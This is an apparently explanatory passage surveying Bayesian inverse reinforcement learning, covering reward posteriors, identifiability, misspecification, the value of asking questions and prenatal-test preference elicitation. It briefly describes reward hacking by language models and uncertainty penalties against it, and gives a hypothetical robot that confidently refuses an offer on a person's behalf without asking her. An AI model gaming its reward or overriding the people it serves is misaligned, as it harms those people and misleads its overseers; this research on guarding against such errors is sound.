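Computing Q-values from a reward requires planning, but the reverse calculation takes one step:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ Σ T(s, a, s′) max Q*(s′, a′), with the maximum taken over the next actions a′.

In the evening-drive example, the flowing motorway has a value of 8 and leads to home, which has a value of 10. With γ = 0.9, the motorway's reward must be 8 − 0.9 × 10 = −1.

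*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) introduced ValueWalk, a sampler based on this idea. It proposes a set of Q-values, computes the likelihood directly from them, and derives the rewards to find their prior probability. A correction factor accounts for the change from rewards to Q-values. Because the calculation is smooth, ValueWalk can also use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the posterior to propose long moves that are still likely to be accepted.

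Successive rewards in a chain resemble one another, so the researchers measured the time per effective sample, which is the time needed to gain as much information as from one independent sample. To separate the effects of the two improvements, they also ran a version of PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The table gives the results in seconds for grid worlds of three sizes.

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
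|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, ValueWalk was 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk. The long moves account for a factor of about 13, and the switch to Q-values accounts for a factor of about 24. On the smallest grid, the researchers found no significant difference between the two methods' posteriors.

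That grid also shows how a full posterior can reveal explanations that a single best reward would hide. The expert walked from one corner to another, where the process ended with a reward of 10, and avoided a square with a reward of −30. The posterior allowed the final square to have a mildly negative reward, but only if other squares had negative rewards too. In that case, the expert might have been heading there just to escape the rest of the grid.

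AVRIL's posterior on the same grid was much narrower, and it assigned extremely low probability to the true rewards of the goal and the dangerous square. It also assigned the dangerous square about the same reward as most other squares, because the demonstrations never entered it. This second error occurred because AVRIL had no model of the environment, and it disappeared when the researchers supplied one.

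ValueWalk also works with continuous states. On three standard control tasks, including landing a simulated spacecraft, it reached the expert's level with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, but it took 2 to 19 hours to train, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) combined the two approaches. Its method, QVIRL, uses variational inference over Q-values instead of rewards. A neural network gives each Q-value a mean and a standard deviation. The method also tracks how the Q-values vary together, because behaviour reveals only the gaps between them. The observer may therefore be sure of a gap but very unsure of both values.

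The researchers compared the methods on 100 random 8 × 8 grids, with five demonstrations of five steps each. If a method's uncertainty is accurate, its 90% intervals should contain the true reward about 90% of the time. The second column shows the score of the policy computed from each posterior, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the best possible one.

| Method | True reward inside the 90% interval | Policy score |
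|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | −22.2 |

AVRIL did badly even though the researchers had tuned λ in its favour. If λ was too low, its estimated posterior stayed near the prior, and if λ was too high, it narrowed almost to a single reward. The comparison tests how well each method computes the posterior but not whether the model of the expert is right, because the simulated experts chose according to the Boltzmann model that all three methods assume.

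QVIRL is also the first Bayesian method to learn from raw images. With 20 demonstrations of each of two Atari video games, it scored 19.7 at Pong and 701 at Space Invaders, slightly below the 20.0 and 740 of a leading imitation method with no posterior. But QVIRL gave much higher probabilities to the expert's actions in new demonstrations, so its measure of uncertainty was more reliable.

### Posteriors over the rewards of language models

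Developers often train language models with a reward model that learns to score answers from people's comparisons. *RewardUQ* (2026) points out that standard reward models give each answer a single score and ignore the uncertainty that comes from limited data. Several groups now infer distributions instead of single scores.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, used Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to infer what a language model's training had rewarded. They first used reinforcement learning to make a model less toxic, with a toxicity classifier supplying the reward. They then paired the trained model's answers with the original model's answers to the same prompts, and treated each pair as a choice of the trained model's answer over the original's. The likelihood has the same form as in the toll road example, with U replaced by the difference between the two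 answers' rewards. Each reward is a weighted sum of features of the text, and the weights have a Gaussian prior centred on zero.

The researchers added the pairs in several rounds, using the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. The posterior narrowed, which showed that the ambiguity was shrinking. If it had widened, that would have suggested conflicting evidence or a poor model. They then trained the original model on the posterior mean, which reduced its toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did. This was a favourable test, because they knew the true reward and could check the answer against it.

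The spread of a posterior can also be used to guard against reward hacking, in which a model finds answers that score well but are not good. According to the survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), developers can subtract a penalty from the scores of answers whose reward is uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) analyses a common approach that may have the opposite effect, because it averages the exponential of the reward over the uncertainty. Applied to the toll-road posterior with α = 1, this approach gives an effective value of log(0.766e² + 0.234e⁻¹) = 1.75, although the mean is 1.30. An uncertain answer would therefore score higher than a certain one with the same mean.

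In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) correct for overestimation when scoring the steps of a model's reasoning. They train several reward models, give more weight to those that fit held-out data, and shift weight towards the lower scores. On four benchmarks that combine images and text, this reduced the average squared error of the scores by 17.2%. When they used the scores to pick one of a model's 16 answers, accuracy rose from 54.96% to 56.50%. The training data recorded whether each line of reasoning went on to reach the correct answer, so this posterior describes the chance of success rather than anyone's preferences.

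## What behaviour cannot reveal about a reward

A learner could compute its posterior exactly and still not learn what someone wants. The posterior may stay wide however long the learner watches, because several rewards make the same behaviour equally probable (partial identifiability). Or it may narrow around the wrong reward, because the learner has the wrong model of how people choose (misspecification). Skalse and Abate (2024) analyse both problems in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and trace them to the behavioural model, the learner's assumption about how a reward leads to behaviour.

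### Rewards that cancel out

Suppose a woman can hire a sports car. Collecting the car gives her a reward of 9, and the bill gives her a reward of −10 one step later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the bill counts as 0.9 × −10 = −9 when she decides, so the two cancel. She hires the car exactly as often as someone who cares about neither the car nor the bill, and an observer who sees only these decisions can never tell the two people apart.

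This is an example of potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. It starts with a potential, Φ, which can be any function that assigns a number to each state. The reward for each transition then changes as follows:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the example, Φ is 10 while she has the car and 0 otherwise. Collecting the car adds 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and settling the bill adds 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. Along any path, the added terms have a discounted sum of

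γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀),

because everything after the starting state cancels. Shaping therefore lowers all the Q-values in a state by the same amount. The gaps between them do not change, so the best action and the Boltzmann probabilities stay the same.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward that fits a noisy expert. They assume that she follows the causal entropy model and that the observer knows α, γ, the transition probabilities and her exact choice probabilities π(a | s). For any function v on the states, the reward

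R(s, a) = (1/α) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s, a, s′) v(s′)

produces her policy, and no other rewards do. The last two terms are a shaping term with Φ = −v, averaged over the possible next states. In an MDP with 10 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 40 numbers. The policy supplies only 30 independent ones, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so 10 remain free, one for each state.

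### What a second environment adds

A Q-value combines the immediate reward with the value of what follows, and an observer can separate the two by watching a case that combines them differently. Suppose another woman has the same tastes but a discount factor of 0.5. The future bill subtracts only 5 from the value of hiring the car, leaving 4, and with α = 1 she hires it 98% of the time. Someone who cares about neither the car nor the bill still hires it half the time.

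Cao and colleagues proved that two such policies for the same reward, with different discount factors or transition probabilities, determine the reward up to an added constant. The observer must know both discount factors and both sets of transition probabilities, and the actions must have sufficiently varied effects. Behaviour cannot reveal the constant, because the constant does not affect any choice.

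The second case must also differ enough from the first. With a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.5, hiring would be worth 0.1 and the second woman would hire the car 52.5% of the time. An observer would need about 1,600 decisions for the difference from 50% to reach two standard errors.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends this kind of result to several other forms of noisy choice. It does not cover experts who always take the best action, or who do so apart from occasional random choices, because their behaviour reveals which action is best but not by how much.

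An expert who makes no mistakes can still reveal the size of a reward if the tasks vary in the right way. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider a person with a private reward that stays the same across tasks, such as a driver's concern for courtesy. Each task adds a known reward, such as one for parking successfully, and the person acts optimally for the sum. Amin and colleagues prove that two private rewards lead to the same behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by a constant.

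If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find the private reward by binary search. It needs an environment where the person can either stay in a state or leave for a reference state worth 0. Suppose the state is worth 0.3 to her, and the learner knows only that its value is between −1 and 1. When the task adds nothing to the state's reward, she stays, so the value is at least 0. When the task subtracts 0.5, she leaves, so the value is at most 0.5. When the task subtracts 0.25, she stays, so the value is at least 0.25. Each demonstration halves the range, and seven are enough to estimate the value to within 0.01. The learner can test all the states at once, so a larger problem does not require more demonstrations.

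A learner seldom has this much control. If someone else sets the tasks, they may repeat the same one forever, and the private reward will remain unknown. The learner would not need the reward, though, because it could copy the first demonstration.

Amin and colleagues therefore also count mistakes. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and it makes a mistake if the policy loses more than ε in average reward per step. The person then demonstrates a better policy. The learner keeps a region of possible rewards, bases each proposal on the reward at its centre, and cuts the region through the centre after each correction. If the reward has d unknown numbers, the learner makes at most 2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε) mistakes. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 1,065 mistakes, so the guarantee is mainly of theoretical interest.

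### Strong preferences or careful choice?

An observer cannot learn the scale of a reward from behaviour, even by changing the environment. The Boltzmann probabilities depend only on α times the Q-values, so doubling every reward and halving α leaves them unchanged in every environment. A person with strong preferences who chooses carelessly behaves exactly like a person with weak preferences who chooses carefully. Cao and colleagues could recover the scale only because they assumed the observer knows α.

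A reward's scale makes no difference to a robot that acts on a single reward, since 5 and 6 rank two options the same way as 50 and 60. But scale matters when a robot averages several candidate rewards. In the toll road example, the road was worth either +2 or −1 to the driver, with probabilities of 0.766 and 0.234 after one trip. The mean is 1.30, so a robot choosing for her would take the toll road.

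Now suppose the second candidate is that the toll road is worth −10 to her and α is 0.1. The product of α and the value is still −1, so the trip is as likely under this candidate as before, and the candidate's probability is again 0.234. But the mean is now 0.766 × 2 − 0.234 × 10 = −0.81, so the robot takes the free road. Although the evidence and the probabilities are the same in both versions, the decision depends on the scale of the second candidate, which cannot be determined from any record of the driver's choices between the two roads.

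An observer could separate the size of the reward from α by changing the value of one option by a known amount. Suppose the toll falls by an amount worth 1 to the driver. Her chance of taking the road rises from 27% to 50% if the road was worth −1 to her and α is 1, but only to 29% if it was worth −10 and α is 0.1. The known task rewards in repeated inverse reinforcement learning set the scale in the same way. But the observer has to learn what the saving is worth to her from something other than her choices. Setting α to 1 for every candidate reward, as is common, avoids the problem by assuming that she would be equally careful under all of them.

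### Can a learner infer the planner as well?

So far the learner has known the form of the choice model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether a learner could infer both how a person chooses and what she wants. They describe the person by a planner p and a reward R. A planner can be any rule that turns a reward into a policy, so hers includes all her biases and mistakes. The learner knows her policy π = p(R) and has to infer p and R.

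Without further assumptions, it is impossible to infer a person's reward from her policy π. For any reward, some planner turns it into π, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces π. Watching her in more environments does not help, because a planner can specify what she does in all of them.

An obvious remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them. They show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

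- The planner ignores the reward and produces π, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.

If a planner and a reward explain the behaviour, applying the planner to the reward produces the policy π. A program that describes the pair therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest one that describes π. Each absurd explanation needs only a description of π and a few more lines of code, so no other explanation can be much simpler than the absurd ones.

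Behaviour also cannot rule out the opposite of the true reward. If p and R are the true planner and reward, a planner that reverses the sign of its input before applying p produces the same behaviour from −R. On this explanation, the person's goals are the opposite of her real ones, and she fails to achieve them every time.

The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which a single symbol stands for the true explanation. The proof assumes a language in which reversing a sign or finding the largest of several numbers takes little code. Every language in ordinary use meets this condition, so the assumption seems safe.

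Two explanations that are "about as simple" as each other can still differ widely in probability, because a standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program length. If reversing the signs took five extra bits, the true explanation would be 32 times as probable as its opposite, so simplicity may give some protection against inferring the opposite reward.

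A simplicity prior does not favour the true explanation over the three absurd ones if the true one is much more complex. If the true explanation took 100 more bits to describe, it would start out about 10³⁰ times less probable, and no observation could change that ratio, because all the explanations predict the same behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this difference in complexity but do not prove it. An accurate account of human biases must be very detailed. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so any account contains information that is not in the behaviour.

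People really do have goals and make plans, but a preference for simplicity would still not pick out the true explanation of their behaviour. Even if that explanation were the shortest way to generate the behaviour, the absurd ones would be just as short.

The premise most open to challenge is that the learner can observe only behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a very strong poker hand, and only one pair of cards would let her opponent, Bob, beat it, but he is betting confidently. If she stays in, she may want to win the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe from his manner that he has the cards. Her behaviour fits both rewards, though they are exact opposites. An observer who could inspect Alice's reasoning might see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, but would first have to know which part of her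 brain represents which.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that modest assumptions about human reasoning may be enough to infer a reward from behaviour. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some assumptions beyond simplicity. The Boltzmann model with a positive α is one such assumption, and it rules out both the planner that ignores the reward and the planner that reverses it. However, it treats every mistake as random, and people make systematic ones.

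According to Skalse and Abate, attempts to relax the assumption have had mixed results. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data and then the reward, but met significant practical difficulties. Chan, Critch and Dragan built in biases from psychology and found that the error in the inferred reward shrank as the model became more accurate. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument proves that a learner needs some assumption about the planner, but not that it must be strong. Whether a modest assumption is enough depends on how much harm a small error does.

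### Which errors in the choice model do harm?

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) consider a learner that sees a person's complete policy and fits a reward to it using the wrong model. They ask whether the fitted reward has the same optimal policies as the true one and, as a stricter test, whether it ranks all policies in the same order. The table gives their results for a learner that uses the Boltzmann model.

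| What the learner gets wrong | Same optimal policies? | Same ranking of all policies? |
|---|---|---|
| The value of α | Yes | Yes |
| The pattern of mistakes, if the best action is still the likeliest | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| The discount factor | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| The transition probabilities | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

A wrong α only rescales the fitted reward. The second row covers cases such as a driver who takes the better of two roads 60% of the time, no matter how much better it is. She does not follow the Boltzmann model, but the fitted reward still favours the better road. A learner that assumes the person never errs has no such guarantee if its model is wrong in any way.

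These results assume that the learner knows the whole policy. With little data, a wrong α can do harm because it changes how much each observation counts, as in the toll road example.

The hired car shows how a wrong discount factor can mislead a learner. Suppose the woman values the car at 8.95 and the bill at −10, and her discount factor is 0.89. Hiring is then worth 8.95 − 8.9 = 0.05 to her. The learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9, so it calculates that hiring would be worth 8.95 − 9 = −0.05 under her true reward, but −8.95 + 9 = 0.05 under the opposite reward, with the car at −8.95 and the bill at 10.

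With α = 10, she hires the car 62% of the time. The learner predicts this rate under the opposite reward, where she dislikes the car and enjoys paying the bill, and 38% under the true one. If the learner starts with even odds on these two rewards and sees 62 hires in 100 decisions, its odds become about 160,000 to 1 in favour of the opposite reward.

The learner will keep predicting her hires correctly as long as nothing changes. But if a friend offers her the car for free, the learner will refuse on her behalf, and its confidence will leave it little reason to ask her first.

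Small errors in the transition probabilities can have the same effect. Suppose someone likes winning, so she bets on heads with a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. A learner that puts the chance at 49% may infer that she likes losing.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that even an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can make the inferred reward very different from the true one. They measure the distance between the two on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies the same way. However small the error, the distance cannot in general be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, at which point the rewards have almost nothing in common. Studies of how much people discount the future give a wide range of estimates, and Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding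 the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

Small errors in the observed policy can have the same effect on this scale. Suppose one woman values the car at 8.95 and another at 9.05, and both have a discount factor of 0.9. Hiring is slightly bad for the first and slightly good for the second, but with α = 1 they hire the car 49% and 51% of the time, so an observer could easily confuse them. The distance does not depend on the size of the stakes, so confusing them counts as a complete reversal, although hiring the car for the first woman would leave her only 0.05 worse off.

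All these results are worst-case, so they rule out a general guarantee but do not measure how large the errors usually are. They also depend on the learner considering a wide range of rewards. A learner that had ruled out the possibility that anyone enjoys paying bills could not have made the mistake about the hired car. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the candidate rewards in this way, but warn that the true reward must be among those that remain.

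### People who are still learning or who dislike risk

The standard models assume that a person's policy stays the same throughout the demonstrations. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated demonstrators who learn by trial and error. In their simplest example, a person has two actions, each of which can produce an apple or a banana. If both actions produce either fruit with equal probability, an expert has no reason to prefer one action, so her choices reveal nothing about which fruit she likes. But a beginner who gets an apple and repeats the action probably likes apples.

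A beginner's behaviour can even distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping. Shaping changes every Q-value in a state by the same amount, which makes no difference to an expert who knows them all. A beginner who has tried only one action compares its result with her initial guesses about the others, so the change affects what she tries next. Giles and Chan tested this with four candidate rewards that would all produce the same expert behaviour. With α = 5 and 500 demonstrations, the observer became almost certain of a beginner's true reward but learned nothing from an expert.

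This works only if the observer knows that the person is learning. In a 5 × 5 grid with 25 equally probable rewards, the true reward started with a probability of 4%, which had barely risen after 181 demonstrations when the observer treated a beginner as an expert. An observer who knew that the person was learning, but was wrong about the details of her learning method, still did well in most cases. However, these demonstrators all followed simple learning rules, and real people may not.

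Standard models also assume that people care only about the average total reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, instead assume that a person maximizes the average of U(total reward), where U is a utility function that describes her attitude to risk. Their example is a choice between €50 for certain and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing.

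Suppose a person's utility U is the square root of her total earnings, and she can choose between a certain €50 and a gamble that pays €150 half the time and nothing otherwise. If she starts with nothing, she prefers the certain €50, which has a utility of 7.07, to the gamble, which has an expected utility of 6.12. If she already has €1,000, she prefers the gamble, which now has an expected utility of 32.77 against 32.40 for the certain €50. A learner that ignores her earlier earnings would treat these choices as inconsistent. It could include her earnings in the description of each state, but the number of states might then grow exponentially with the length of the task.

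Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a five-step task with monetary rewards. Ten gave answers that depended on how much they had already earned, a dependence the standard models cannot represent. The sample was small, but the task was very simple, and longer tasks give people more opportunities to behave this way.

In the new model, behaviour in one environment usually fits many utility functions, even when the observer knows the reward. Lazzati and Metelli proved that the utility function becomes unique if the observer knows all the person's optimal policies in every possible environment. They left open the harder problem of inferring the reward and the attitude to risk together.

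## Acting on a posterior: when the mean is enough and when a question is worth asking

After one trip in the toll road example, the posterior gave probability 0.766 to the road being worth +2 to the driver and 0.234 to −1. A robot choosing for her by the mean, 1.30, would take the toll road. Ramachandran and Amir proved that averaging the candidate rewards and then planning once, for the average, works in any MDP.

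### Planning for the average reward

The proof starts from Ng and Russell's formula for the value of a policy π, V = (I − γP_π)^(-1) R. Write w(s, π) for the row of the inverse matrix that holds the expected discounted visits from state s. These visits depend on the policy and the transition probabilities but not on the reward. The value of a policy is therefore linear in the reward, and its average over the posterior is

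E[V_π(s, R)] = E[w(s, π)·R] = w(s, π)·E[R].

The right-hand side is the value of π when the reward is E[R], the posterior mean. The policy that is best for the mean reward is therefore also best on average over the posterior. It also has the smallest expected loss, because the loss is V*(s, R) − V_π(s, R) and the average of V*(s, R) does not depend on π.

In the toll road example, the robot is uncertain what the road is worth but behaves exactly as if it were certain the value is 1.30. The robot can also do better than the driver it learned from. If the road is worth +2 and α is 1, she takes it on 88% of her trips and gets 1.76 on average, while the robot takes it every time and gets 2.

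Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem more broadly than their proof allows. They put the losses from all starting states into one vector and claim that the same policy minimizes its expected length under any p-norm. This is true for p = 1, where the losses add up, but it can fail for p = 2, the straight-line length. Suppose two rewards, R1 and R2, are equally probable, and a policy must choose option A or B in each of two starting states. In the first state, A loses 9 under R2 and B loses 10 under R1. In the second state, A loses 9 under R1 and B loses 10 under R2. A is better in both states under the mean reward, and choosing it in both gives a loss vector of length 9 under either reward. Switching to B in the second state gives a length of 0 under R1 and 13.5 under R2, or 6.7 on average. The theorem still holds for the usual purpose of minimizing the expected loss from a given start.

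The proof also assumes that the agent cares only about the average, that its candidate rewards share a common scale, and that it expects no further information about the reward that could change its plan.

### When bad outcomes count for more

The toll road has a 23% chance of being the wrong choice. A cautious robot might judge each road by its average value over only the worst 10% of the posterior, a criterion called conditional value at risk. The toll road then scores −1 and the free road 0, so the robot takes the free road. It would prefer the toll road only if it averaged over more than the worst 35%.

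Bajgar and colleagues compared the two criteria on the random grids they used to test QVIRL. Scores of 0 and 100 again stand for a random policy and the best one under the true reward. With rewards sampled by ValueWalk, the policy for the mean reward scored 112.1 on average over the posterior and 59.9 over its worst tenth. (An average above 100 is possible because some candidate rewards offer more than the true one.) A policy chosen to do well over the worst tenth scored 107.7 and 62.1. That is 4.4 points lower on average and 2.2 higher over the worst tenth, a gain smaller than the standard errors. The policy that was optimal under the true reward scored only −4.1 over the worst tenth, because it crossed squares that the demonstrations gave no information about.

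Another cautious standard requires a policy to be probably approximately correct, meaning that its expected return is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recommend it for safety-critical uses. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, neither road qualifies. The toll road falls short by 1 with probability 23%, and the free road by 2 with probability 77%. The robot needs more evidence to meet this standard.

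### Probability and scale

A choice based on the mean also depends on the scale of each candidate. Replacing −1 with −10 in the toll road example made the mean negative, so the robot took the free road. Boutilier (2003) pointed out that decisions based on an average over utility functions depend on how one writes each function, and examined when they are sensible.

Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014), in *Loudness*, showed that probability and scale enter the decision only through their product. Rescale each candidate so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1. To keep the decisions the same, multiply each candidate's probability by the range it had before, and then divide by the total. They call the result the candidate's loudness. In the toll road example, the ranges are 2 and 1, so the candidate of +2 has a loudness of

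0.766 × 2 / (0.766 × 2 + 0.234 × 1) = 0.87.

With −10 as the other candidate, its loudness is 0.40. There are only two roads, so the louder candidate determines the choice.

Evidence can justify the probabilities, but Fallenstein and Stiennon doubt that anything comparable always justifies the scales. If a learner knows another agent only through its choices, they see no reason to suppose that the agent's preferences are, say, twice as strong under one hypothesis as under another. Choosing the scales resembles deciding how much weight to give each member of a society. But a robot that is unsure about one person's preferences can find out more, whereas no fact could show which of two people with conflicting interests is "right".

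### What an answer is worth

Suppose the robot can ask the driver what the toll road is worth to her, and she answers reliably. With probability 0.766 she says +2, and the robot takes the toll road. With probability 0.234 she says −1, and the robot takes the free road, which is worth 0. The expected value with the question is 0.766 × 2 + 0.234 × 0 = 1.53. Without it, the expected value was 1.30, so asking adds 0.23, which is the probability that the answer prevents a mistake (0.234) times the size of the mistake (1). This gain is called the value of information, and the robot should ask if the burden of asking is less than 0.23.

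The posterior-mean theorem does not cover this case, because the robot no longer follows one policy under both rewards. Its choice of road, and therefore the visits w, now depends on the driver's answer. The mean is still enough to choose a road if the robot cannot ask, but it is not enough to determine whether asking is worthwhile, since a robot certain of 1.30 would gain nothing from an answer.

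In general, if y is the answer, the value of information is

Σ P(y) max_π E[V_π | y] − max_π E[V_π], summing over the possible answers.

The value of information is never negative. Let π₀ be the best policy before asking. After any answer, the agent can still follow π₀, so its best policy given that answer is at least as good as π₀. Averaged over the answers, π₀ has the same expected value as before. The value of information is zero only if π₀ remains one of the best policies after every possible answer.

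The argument holds only if asking does not itself reduce the agent's reward and the agent interprets the answer correctly. Suppose the driver's answers are right only 60% of the time but the robot believes them completely. The expected value then drops to 0.83, and the robot would do better not to ask. The agent must also be free to keep its original plan, which it can't do if the human's answer is binding.

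A robot that knows how unreliable the answers are cannot lose by listening, but it may gain little. If the answers are right 90% of the time, the question is worth 0.06, about a quarter of its value with reliable answers. Below about 87%, it is worth nothing, because the toll road's mean stays positive even after an answer of −1.

More observation may be worthless for the same reason. Suppose α = 1 and the robot watches one more trip before choosing. If the driver takes the free road, the mean falls to 0.04, which is still positive, so the robot would take the toll road whatever it saw. But two free-road trips would change its choice, so watching two more trips is worth 0.10, and a robot that considered only one observation at a time would stop watching too early.

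The value of information also depends on how the candidate rewards are scaled. With −10 in place of −1, the robot takes the free road if it has no answer, and a reliable answer is worth 1.53 instead of 0.23. A complete answer removes the need to average the candidates, but whether the question is worth asking still depends on their scales.

### Recommending a prenatal test

Chajewska, Koller and Parr had already combined these steps for medical decision support in 2000, seven years before Ramachandran and Amir's theorem. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* describes their program for advising pregnant women on testing for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome. A woman could have no test, amniocentesis or chorionic villus sampling, and would then decide whether to continue the pregnancy. Both tests raise the risk of miscarriage. Chorionic villus sampling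 raises it more, but is more accurate and doctors can do it earlier.

The best choice depends heavily on how the woman feels about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome. Doctors often applied a single set of utilities to everyone, which led to the standard advice that all women over 35 should have a test. Asking each woman for her own utilities was impractical because the model had 108 outcomes and interviewers could cover about ten an hour.

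The interviewer usually asks a woman whether she would prefer a given outcome for sure or a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. The best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, so if she is indifferent at p = 0.7, her utility for the given outcome is 0.7. Fixing these endpoints also puts all the candidates for her utility function on a common scale, though only by convention.

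Interviewers normally repeat the question with different values of p until they find the point of indifference. Chajewska and colleagues instead treated each utility as a random variable, with a prior estimated from other women's answers, and asked only what the decision required. The program repeats four steps:

1. Find the best strategy for the mean of the current distribution. The expected utility of a strategy is the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility, so it is linear in the utilities and the mean is enough.
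2. Estimate the expected loss from stopping now. The program samples utility functions from the distribution, finds the best strategy for each, and averages how much better it is than the current recommendation. If the result is below a chosen threshold, the program stops and gives its recommendation.
3. Otherwise, ask whether the utility of some outcome is above or below some p, choosing the outcome and p with the highest value of information.
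4. Condition the distribution on the answer and return to the first step.

The expected loss in the second step equals the value of learning the woman's whole utility function. In the toll road example it is 0.23, so the program would stop asking if the threshold were 0.25 and keep asking if it were 0.1.

In principle, the third step has to consider infinitely many values of p, but Chajewska and colleagues proved that when utilities are independent of one another, the best p is always a value at which two strategies are equally good. The number of strategies that can be best as one outcome's utility varies is at most the number of nodes in the decision tree, so the program has only a short list of values to check.

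They tested the program on the recorded utilities of 51 women, estimating the prior from four fifths of the women and advising the rest. The ranges in the table cover different ages of the mother, and losses are on the scale from 0 to 1.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Largest number of questions | 16 | 16 |
| Average loss | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
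| Largest loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

A few questions were therefore usually enough, even with 108 outcomes. The values of p were on average 0.21 away from the woman's point of indifference, which matters because people answer most reliably when the choice is not close. The program usually overestimated the loss, so it tended to ask more questions than necessary. However, the largest loss under the looser threshold shows that the average loss can be small even when an individual gets a poor recommendation.

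The procedure also treats every answer as exact. One wrong answer permanently rules out the woman's true utility function, much as one odd action ruled out the true reward under the assumption that experts act perfectly. A model of noisy answers, such as the Boltzmann model, would avoid this but would require more questions.

*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* describes the strategy as myopically optimal, because it picks the best single question without accounting for what later questions could add. Planning sequences of questions would avoid the problem with the two extra trips, but Chajewska and colleagues considered the full calculation intractable. Their stopping rule offers some protection, since it is based on everything the program does not know and not only on the next answer.

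Two related papers dealt with where the distribution comes from. In *Utilities as Random Variables* (2013, first presented in 2000), Chajewska and Koller learned a prior from a population. They assumed that people fall into several groups whose members have similar utilities, and used the data to estimate what each group was like. Models with three groups fitted the prenatal data best, although 51 women were too few to establish that the groups were real. An interviewer can also use such a prior to spot a woman's very unusual answers and check them for mistakes. In *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior* (2001), Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit used behaviour rather than answers as evidence, which brought the approach close to inverse reinforcement learning.

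### Choosing which demonstration to request

A learner that relies on demonstrations can also choose which ones to request. In active inverse reinforcement learning, which Lopes and colleagues introduced in 2009, the learner picks a situation and the expert shows what she would do there. This saves the expert's time and lets the learner ask about dangerous situations that rarely occur in ordinary recordings.

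The best demonstration to request depends on whether the goal is to learn the reward or to act well. Bajgar and colleagues illustrate this with two states. In the first, one action is worth either 5 or 7, with equal probability, and the other is worth 1. In the second, each of two actions is independently worth 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1. Lopes's method requests a demonstration where it is most uncertain about the expert's action probabilities. With α = 2, it picks the first state, where learning the exact reward has no value for acting because the better action is already certain. In the second state, an arbitrary choice earns 1 less than the better action with probability 0.09, so full information is worth 0.09.

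Uncertainty about the expert's next action is an even worse guide. A 2023 method by Kweon and colleagues requests demonstrations that start where her actions are hardest to predict. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on a grid with a "jail" square that an agent can never leave. Every action there is equally good, so a noisy expert acts at random, and her actions stay unpredictable however much the learner knows. The method requested demonstrations from the jail every time and learned nothing useful.

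Bajgar and colleagues' own method, PAC-EIG, starts from the learner's current policy. It requests the demonstration that should reveal the most about whether the policy's action in each state is correct, nearly correct or clearly wrong. On the jail grid, it found an optimal policy within 10 requests in all 16 runs.

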